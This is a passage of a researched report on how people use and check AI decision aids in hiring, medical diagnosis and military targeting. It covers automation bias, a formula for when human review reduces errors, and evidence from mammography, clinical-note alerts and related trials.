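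The AI interviews covered an average of 6.8 topics, against 5.5 in the human interviews. Human interviewers ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant did not meet some requirement, compared with 7 per cent for the AI. Many of those early endings were probably justified, but recruiters still had more information when the AI did the interviewing. However, 5 per cent of applicants refused to talk to the AI and another 7 per cent ran into technical failures.

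The recruiters still made the decision, but they gave applicants whom the AI had interviewed fewer low scores and more medium ones, and relied less on the interview and more on the language test. Part of the improvement may have come from separating interviewing from judging. Recruiters who conducted an interview also judged it, while those who reviewed an AI interview had not taken part in it. Having a human colleague ask the questions might have produced some of the same benefit.

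*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that the experiment involved one provider, one labour market and one type of job. After the experiment ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm. The biggest limit for employers is that the firm did little screening before the interview. It removed online applicants who had given too little detail, then tried to interview nearly everyone else. The results support using AI to gather information for a person who considers almost every applicant, but they are a poor guide to a tool that shows the recruiter only 100 of 1,000 applicants.

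### Do doctors consider more diagnoses with AI?

For a difficult case, doctors draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AMIE, a language model from Google, improved such lists. Twenty clinicians worked on 302 notoriously hard published cases. They first wrote a list without help, then revised it, either with search engines and reference works alone or with AMIE as well.

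The doctors' median list grew from six diagnoses unaided to seven with search and eight with AMIE. The correct diagnosis was on 34 per cent of the unaided lists, 44 per cent of those revised with search and 52 per cent of those revised with AMIE. With AMIE, 73 lists gained the correct diagnosis and 11 lost it, so the model mostly widened the doctors' thinking in a useful way. But AMIE's own lists included the correct diagnosis 59 per cent of the time, so the doctors would have done better by adding all its suggestions to their own.

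People with less experience may gain the most. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians at four levels of experience diagnosed rare blood diseases. The differences between the levels disappeared after the physicians saw the models' candidate diagnoses. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial with 68 students. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85 per cent of the students with a language model chose the right diagnosis, compared with none of those without one.

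Access to a good model does not always help. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors with GPT-4 may have gained so little because they stuck to their first ideas and dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test this explanation.

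A list can also narrow what doctors consider. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's single best diagnosis, its five most likely diagnoses in order, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the five-item list were not significantly more accurate than those without AI, even though it gave them the most alternatives. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they followed it 63 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 per cent for radiologists who saw a single wrong diagnosis.

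These percentages are imprecise because they come from the few cases in which GPT-4 was wrong. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, but part of that gain may have come from better answers. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases in that format, while its top suggestion on the five-item list was right in only 65 per cent. Still, the radiologists' behaviour makes sense, because a ranked list of five can look as though somebody has already considered the alternatives.

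The two main studies differ in when doctors saw the AI's suggestions, which may explain their results. McDuff and colleagues had doctors write their own list before they saw AMIE's, so AMIE could only add to or displace ideas the doctors already had. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists saw GPT-4's ranking from the start.

### Are human lists any better?

Human lists are short and biased too. Two-thirds of the unaided doctors' lists in the AMIE study did not include the right diagnosis. The DASH 2 crews produced three options, and about half of the DASH 3 crews' options would not have worked. At the Fortune 500 company that Li and colleagues studied, recruiters chose interviewees who were less likely to be hired than those the models picked. An organisation that stopped using AI to generate options in order to keep humans in control would often end up with a worse list.

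Human screeners differ from one another, so an applicant whom one overlooks may be accepted by another. Suppose a suitable applicant applies to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects 30 per cent of suitable people. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five reject her is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. If all five use the same program with the same settings, the chance is 30 per cent. Real recruiters share many prejudices, so the human figure is higher than 0.2 per cent, but a widely used program can still be worse for some applicants than a group of less accurate recruiters.

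The same is true of an army whose staffs all use one planning tool. Two copies of the tool will probably leave out the same route, whereas two human staffs might overlook different ones. An enemy who learns which routes the tool tends to recommend can prepare for them.

### Getting the missing options back

The most direct remedy is for a person to write a separate list before seeing the program's, then combine the two. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, this ends the proposer's monopoly. If the doctors' and AMIE's misses had been unrelated, combined lists would have included the right diagnosis in about 73 per cent of cases (1 − 0.66 × 0.41). The real figure would be lower, because some cases are hard for everyone, but it could not be below the 59 per cent AMIE achieved alone. The doctor still has to write a full list, and the extra diagnoses may require more tests.

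Making an independent shortlist from 1,000 applicants would take all the work the tool was meant to save. An employer can instead have someone read a random sample of the rejections. In the example with 900 rejections, six of them suitable, a sample of 50 has only a 29 per cent chance of including even one suitable person, so it is a poor way to rescue people. But an employer that does this for 40 vacancies will read 2,000 rejected applications and find about 13 suitable ones, enough for a rough estimate of how many the tool misses. If the employer samples only applicants just below the cut-off, it will probably find more suitable people for the same effort, but it will learn nothing about those the tool ranked near the bottom.

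A company can also change what the tool looks for. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* proposes a program that shortlists applicants whom the manager would probably overlook but who nearly meet the manager's standards. In simulations, this produced a more diverse group of hires than other fairness rules did, with little loss of quality. In planning, a second tool might similarly look for sound options unlike those the staff usually choose.

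Another proposal is for AI to argue for and against each option. The nearest test is *From Text to Trust* (2025), in which people made decisions with an AI recommendation and written analyses from a language model. They were most accurate when an algorithm selected the most informative analyses. This is encouraging, but the study did not test opposing arguments. Spitzer and colleagues' results also suggest that reasons help more than a ranking does. But arguments about the listed options cannot restore one that is missing. A reviewer would have to ask something else, such as what the program considered and dropped, or what a planner with the opposite priorities would propose.

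Oregon's safety net suggests a cheaper measure, which is to make it easier to reject the whole list. A hiring manager who can get 20 more names by the afternoon has a much stronger veto than one who must advertise again. A commander who can keep a drone over the truck for another hour can turn down all ten strike options without losing the target. This works even when nobody knows what the list has left out, but it requires spare resources, such as the extra drone.

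## Can people catch an AI system's mistakes?

People who check a machine can accept its mistakes or reject its correct answers. In 2003, failures in the automatic tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles helped cause two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to an error in a decision aid and partly to the habit of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

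Organisations usually justify human verification by pointing to accidents like the Patriot shootdowns, in which the system misidentified friendly aircraft. Whether verification reduces errors overall depends just as much on how often the people checking misread correct data, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

### When does a check reduce errors?

Suppose a machine is right with probability a. A reviewer catches a share c of its errors and wrongly overturns a share f of its correct outputs. The final errors are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer created:

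final error rate = (1 − a)(1 − c) + a × f

Without the reviewer, the error rate would be 1 − a. Review therefore helps only when

c / f > a / (1 − a)

A reviewer reduces errors only if the share of wrong outputs they catch, divided by the share of correct outputs they overturn, is greater than the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. For a reviewer who catches half the errors and overturns 5 per cent of the correct outputs, that ratio is 10. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, there are nine correct outputs per error, and this reviewer lowers the error rate slightly, from 10 to 9.5 per cent. If it is right 98 per cent of the time, there are 49, and the same reviewer nearly triples the error rate, from 2 to 5.9 per cent.

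| Machine is right | Errors without review | Errors after review (c = 0.5, f = 0.05) | Errors after better review (c = 0.8, f = 0.02) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 9.5% | 3.8% |
| 95% | 5% | 7.3% | 2.9% |
| 98% | 2% | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 1% | 5.5% | 2.2% |

In the bottom rows, the final error rate is close to f. Once a machine is very accurate, nearly all the remaining errors are correct answers that reviewers changed, so preventing needless changes becomes more useful than helping reviewers catch more mistakes.

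The formula gives all errors equal weight, which is often wrong. If leaving a machine's error in place is k times as bad as overturning a correct output, c/f only has to exceed a / (1 − a) divided by k. With a machine that is right 98 per cent of the time, the weaker reviewer in the table is worth having if k is more than 4.9. An officer who can only cancel strikes would probably meet this condition, since most people would consider a mistaken killing more than five times as bad as cancelling a strike that should have gone ahead. The case for having a recruiter who overturns a program's rankings is weaker, because both kinds of mistake deny a suitable person a job.

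The formula also overestimates reviewers because it assumes that anyone who notices an error knows the right answer. A doctor may correctly reject a program's diagnosis and then choose another wrong one.

### How much time does a check need?

A reviewer's chance of catching a mistake, c, depends on how long they can look. The US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would give a 20-person targeting cell 72 person-seconds per decision. If two people have to review every decision, each gets 36 seconds, assuming they take no breaks and do nothing else.

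Checking an AI system's output can take much longer when the person doesn't have the original material at hand. In a British study of experienced mammogram readers, who had the images in front of them, the median reading time was 25 seconds when the AI had marked nothing and 34 seconds when it had made four or more marks, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. An officer who wants to check a translated message has to find the original and then someone who understands the dialect, which could take an hour.

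When there are too many outputs to check, people have to choose which ones to review. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to find a language model's mistakes in grading 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades.

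Selective checking works only if the errors are where people look. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of the outputs and catches 80 per cent of the errors in them catches only 8 per cent of all the errors. To do much better, the reviewer needs a good idea of what the AI system gets wrong.

People also tend to turn to AI for difficult problems, where they would struggle to check its work. For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German campus three times over six months. In the last survey, 74 per cent said they used AI for difficult problems. Fewer than half solved the hardest of four mathematical problems, and participants' confidence in their answer exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. Only 23 people took part in that survey and the study had no control group, so it can't establish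 that AI caused the overconfidence.

### Why are rare errors harder to find?

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. People who almost never find anything tend to stop looking sooner.

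A more accurate machine makes fewer errors, so its reviewer rarely sees one, much like the volunteers who hardly ever saw a tool. The reviewer also has better reasons to trust the machine. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found significantly more automation bias errors when an aid's accuracy was constantly high than when it varied. Wrong advice also hurt the students in the battlefield experiment more when the aid was usually right.

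As a machine gets more accurate, its reviewer probably catches a smaller share of its errors. But for review to keep reducing errors, that share has to grow relative to the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overturns. If a machine is right 99 per cent of the time and its reviewer catches 30 per cent of the errors, review helps only if the reviewer wrongly overturns fewer than one in 330 correct outputs. A reviewer who trusts the machine may well overturn very few, but one who overturns nothing has no effect on the error rate.

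Most experiments on automation bias can't show the full effect of errors being rare, because researchers need many errors to get a result. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half the mammograms came from women with cancer, whereas fewer than one woman in a hundred has it in ordinary screening. In the mammography studies below, the AI was wrong in 30 to 47 per cent of the test cases. Real reviewers see far fewer mistakes and may be less alert to them. On the other hand, participants in an experiment know that no patient will suffer if they make a mistake, so they may be less careful.

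### Radiologists with a misleading assistant

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The researchers had written these ratings themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

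The right-hand column of the table applies the formula to those 40 mammograms. The suggestions were right for 28 of them, so anyone who accepted every suggestion would have had an error rate of 30 per cent.

| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Resulting error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
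| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The less experienced groups did worse than if they had accepted every answer from the supposed AI, and the most experienced group did only about one percentage point better, even though the system was much less accurate than anything a clinic would buy. For this group, c/f was about 2.6, so their checking would not have helped if the system had been right more than 72 per cent of the time.

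This calculation is strict because it counts any difference from the correct category as an error, even a small one that might not change what happens to the patient. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every image, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done alone. But they were far more likely to be wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Radiologists who averaged more than 15 years of experience were less affected, but they still made more errors when the suggestion was wrong.

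*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the program missed and 14 healthy women whose images it wrongly marked.

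On the cancers the program missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71 per cent alone to 39 per cent with AI. The program did not label these women healthy, but readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that they were. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these images, 0.44 compared with 0.47. This change was small compared with the fall in detection, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless.

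The program's false alarms did not make the readers less accurate. Among the healthy women it wrongly flagged, the share whom readers correctly cleared rose from 21 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Readers cleared so few without AI that the images must have looked suspicious to people too. The program displays a score from 0 to 100 beside each mark, so a low score may have reassured readers who would otherwise have recalled the woman. On one normal mammogram, where the program gave scores of 35 and 10, six of the ten readers marked a false alarm without AI and only two did so with it.

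The researchers conclude that developers should set thresholds to minimise missed cancers, since people can dismiss false alarms. But a lower threshold produces more marks, and AuntMinnie reports that the researchers also want to avoid extra marks because they slow reading. Readers might also get worse at ignoring false marks if most marks were false.

Less experienced readers may be unable to dismiss false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for bulges in blood vessels on 20 brain scans. When the AI marked something harmless, the share of those scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 60 to 47 per cent among moderately experienced readers. It stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced readers. These percentages come from only 30 readings per group,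 but they fit Dratsch and colleagues' finding that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too pessimistic.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, so none of this means they should work without it. With AI, they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI has marked the right area, but it may also explain why people miss cancers elsewhere.

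### Do explanations help doctors notice?

A doctor might be able to spot bad reasoning if a program shows how it reached its answer. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They were shown some predictions from a standard model and others from a model with a systematic bias. Half the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

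| What the clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the damage from the biased model by about two points, which could easily be due to chance, even though they revealed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed the model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A doctor who knew that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia could reject the answer, but only after realising that the highlighted patch on the X-ray meant the model was using bone density.

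The harm from the biased model was about four times as large as the benefit from the standard model. If a hospital's software gave biased predictions for more than about 20 per cent of patients and standard predictions for the rest, clinicians who saw no explanations would be better off ignoring it.

Other results on image explanations are similar. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding an image that showed what had influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain.

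Language models give their reasons in words, which are easier to follow than a coloured patch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

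About 70 per cent of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the loss in those cases was probably about twice as large. Every doctor had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. But flawed recommendations were still a serious problem after the training, even though using the AI was optional.

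### Biased shortlists

Recruiters face a different difficulty, because a biased recommendation can be reasonable in itself. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose three of five job candidates, with four minutes for each choice. Two candidates were white, two were equally qualified and Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. A simulated AI recommended some of the candidates, with varying degrees of racial bias.

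| AI recommendations for high-status jobs | Chance that a participant chose more white candidates |
| --- | --- |
| None | 49% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 75% |
| Always the white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards non-white candidates | 25% |
| Always the non-white candidates | 9% |

Participants' choices matched the AI's bias almost exactly when its recommendations were moderately biased. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices a great deal when the AI always favoured non-white candidates.

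This effect is large, but it does not quite show a failure to notice mistakes. All four main candidates were suitable and participants had to pick three, so letting the AI decide between them did not make any one choice worse. Each participant saw the severely biased AI only once and could hardly have recognised the pattern. A company that makes thousands of such choices would still discriminate, even if its recruiters carefully checked each recommendation against the CVs.

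The participants were also members of the public recruited online, and most had little or no hiring experience. In 15 per cent of the trials they picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. Wilson and colleagues excluded those trials because the participants had evidently not paid attention, but busy recruiters don't always pay attention either.

### Friend or enemy?

The best evidence from a military task comes from an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries a partly hidden aeroplane for seven or ten seconds and asked whether it belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. Participants then received advice that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

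People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25 per cent among those who knew a little more and fell to 16 per cent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because a little knowledge makes people overconfident. However, the figures include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how often the advice changed people's answers, not how often it misled them.

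Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point to study how they responded to wrong advice. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had also been to university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could work out the answer from the picture, civilians switched to the AI's wrong answer 18.2 per cent of the time and cadets 8.3 per cent. These figures are adjusted for differences such as sex and practice scores.

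Kahn and colleagues cautiously credit the cadets' training, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, about what guessing would produce. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment should account for some of this, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians also took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, whereas the cadets took part in 2025.

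One result does suggest good judgement by the cadets. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. It mattered little to the cadets whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

### Does relying on AI weaken the skill to check it?

A reviewer's ability to catch mistakes could also decline over the years if the AI does the work that used to keep the reviewer in practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the video. The 19 doctors were all very experienced and still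 did some examinations without the AI.

In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. If this difference is due to loss of skill, the doctors missed adenomas in about one in 17 of these later patients that they would have found a few months earlier.

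Critics noted that the study was not a randomised trial, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired doctors find less. Several months also seems a short time to lose a skill practised for decades. The doctors may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, a habit that would be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

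When a clinic's AI breaks down, patients get a less thorough examination whether clinicians have lost a skill or formed a bad habit. The difference matters for prevention, because a lost skill needs regular practice without the AI, while a reminder might correct a bad habit. Regular work without the AI would also show which explanation is right, since the clinic could see whether detection rates recover after a few days.

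### What makes people better at checking?

The most promising method is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This may be why the AI's lists helped the doctors in McDuff and colleagues' study more than the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study. Participants in Kahn and colleagues' study also committed to a judgement first, and even the civilians rejected most of the wrong advice. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison with the mammogram studies, but the results all suggest that judging first helps.

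Having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's output does not fully protect against its mistakes. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms alone and then again with AI. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A hospital that treats agreement between doctor and AI as a sign of certainty should therefore use the confidence the doctor recorded before using the AI.

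An organisation can also lower f, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overturn, by asking a second person to confirm any override. Suppose two reviewers each catch half the errors and wrongly overturn 5 per cent of the correct outputs, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both must agree to change an answer, they catch only a quarter of the errors but overturn only 0.25 per cent of the correct outputs. With a machine that is right 98 per cent of the time, this lowers the error rate from 2 per cent to 1.7 per cent, whereas a single reviewer would raise it to 5.9 per cent. The second reviewer only has to look at the 6 per cent of cases that the first wants to change. This rule could suit a busy clinic, but it is a poor one for air strikes, where one person's doubt should usually be enough to stop the attack.

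The evidence on training is mixed. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had general training on language models, but it did not protect them from the AI's mistakes. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, some participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing candidates. This seemed to make them up to 13 per cent more likely to choose people who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then worked through cases with a chatbot. Practice of this kind seems more useful than a lecture alone, especially if students find out afterwards where the chatbot was wrong.

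Better displays have to do more than add an explanation. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their own decisions. The British readers' experience supports showing probabilities, since low scores seem to have reassured them about false alarms. But when a program misses a cancer altogether, it displays no score. A screen could instead show areas the program rated just below its threshold, or require the reader to look over the whole breast before any marks appear.

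Planting errors makes them less rare for reviewers. Airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real luggage, so that screeners see threats often enough to keep looking for them. In a follow-up to their 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues reduced misses by giving volunteers short bursts of practice with feedback, in which targets were common. If an AI is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, a hospital could add enough false outputs that reviewers see errors in 5 per cent. Staff would have to remove every planted error before anyone acted on it, which is easy for a mammogram but much riskier in a fast-moving targeting cell.

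Planted cases also let an organisation measure its reviewers. If reviewers catch 45 out of 100 planted errors, c is about 45 per cent, give or take ten percentage points. To estimate f, the organisation needs many outputs that it knows are correct, such as scan readings confirmed by biopsy. When a machine is right 99 per cent of the time, even a reviewer who catches every error adds more errors than they remove if f is above about 1 per cent. To be reasonably sure that f is below that, the organisation would need to see the reviewer check 300 correct outputs without overturning any.

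## When should AI check the person, or handle a case alone?

A person who checks an AI's answers has to find the occasional mistake among answers that are mostly right. To avoid this, an organisation can have the person decide first and use the AI to check that decision, or it can divide the work by case, so that some cases get less human attention than others, or none. The best evidence on both approaches comes from medicine, where doctors often learn later whether the person or the AI was right.

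### An alert after the radiologist has decided

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered 461,818 women at 12 sites where radiologists could also use an AI program called Vara.

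Vara tags the least suspicious examinations as normal before anyone reads them. For the most suspicious ones, its "safety net" shows nothing while the radiologist reads the images. If the radiologist calls the examination normal, an alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist can change the assessment or reject the alert. The table shows the results for the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the program.

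| Safety net | Examinations |
| --- | --- |
| Score high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called the images normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the assessment | 1,077 |
| Clinic recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors confirmed cancer | 204 |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Cancer is much rarer than that in ordinary screening, so an alert gave the radiologist a good reason to look again. Radiologists still rejected just over half the alerts, and only follow-up over two or three years can show how many of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers found after alerts would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

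Overall, the researchers estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it, while recalling slightly fewer women. But the study was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the program, and some used it for the scans tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest, so the researchers had to adjust for this. Before the adjustment, radiologists recalled more women with the program (44.5 per 1,000) than without it (38.4), so the recall finding depends heavily on the statistical method. Some of the researchers also worked for the company that makes Vara.

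More than half of the estimated gain came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts. Some of these growths would never become dangerous, so finding more of them can lead to needless treatment.

### Checking a clinician's notes

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model in a similar way. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. As an officer types up a visit, GPT-4o reads the notes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer can ignore a yellow signal but must open and acknowledge a red one before continuing.

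Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The final version runs whenever the officer finishes an important part of the notes.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without the AI tool. Independent physicians rated the notes from a sample of visits and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with AI. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. OpenAI, which makes the tool's underlying model, GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse it.

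An alert prevents an error only if somebody acts on it:

share of errors corrected = share the program flags × share of those the person then corrects

If a program flags 80 per cent of errors and people correct only a quarter of those, it will prevent just 20 per cent of all errors. Penda had this problem in the first month, when officers who saw red alerts left the flagged issue unresolved almost as often as colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Officers resolved many more alerts after Penda coached them and showed them how they compared with their peers.

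A randomised trial at Penda then measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 per cent of those whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit, though it could have missed a modest one. Treatment rarely failed even without the tool, which left little room for improvement.

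The trial also examined how officers responded to 1,000 red alerts. Expert reviewers rated 92 per cent of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The reviewers thought the officer's response was justified in only 28 per cent of cases. Officers had no extra incentives to use the tool in this trial.

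### What the program never hears about

Physicians in the Penda trial also rated the notes and judged the diagnoses and treatment plans better with AI. A study in Nigeria gives reason to be careful with such ratings. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 health workers at two clinics examined patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after comments from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient and assessed both versions of the plan without knowing which was the revised one.

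The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients and their diagnoses for 41 per cent. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement.

The model averaged 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of all the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

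This result also weakens the idea that people can judge AI advice well if they form their own view first. The Nigerian health workers had each written a full plan and knew the model could be wrong. But they had less training than the physicians and may not have known enough to tell good advice from bad.

A mammogram program analyzes the same images as the radiologist. The model in Nigeria had only the health worker's notes, so if the worker never asked about a symptom, the model could not use it to correct the diagnosis. But missing information was only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had noted, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

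A program can still prompt someone to collect new information. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. She says the child "would have just gone home" without the tool.

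### Why combining two good opinions can fail

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how well doctors combine AI's opinion with their own. In the experiment, first reported in 2023, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both.

In one version, radiologists assessed each patient first without AI and then with it. The researchers found no evidence that the order affected the quality of the diagnoses, although the radiologists became faster as they got used to the software. This is some evidence against a large benefit from having doctors form an opinion first, at least for radiologists who see probabilities.

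The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the predictions were very confident and fell when they were uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve the radiologists' accuracy, so in principle a radiologist with AI should have been more accurate than either alone.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

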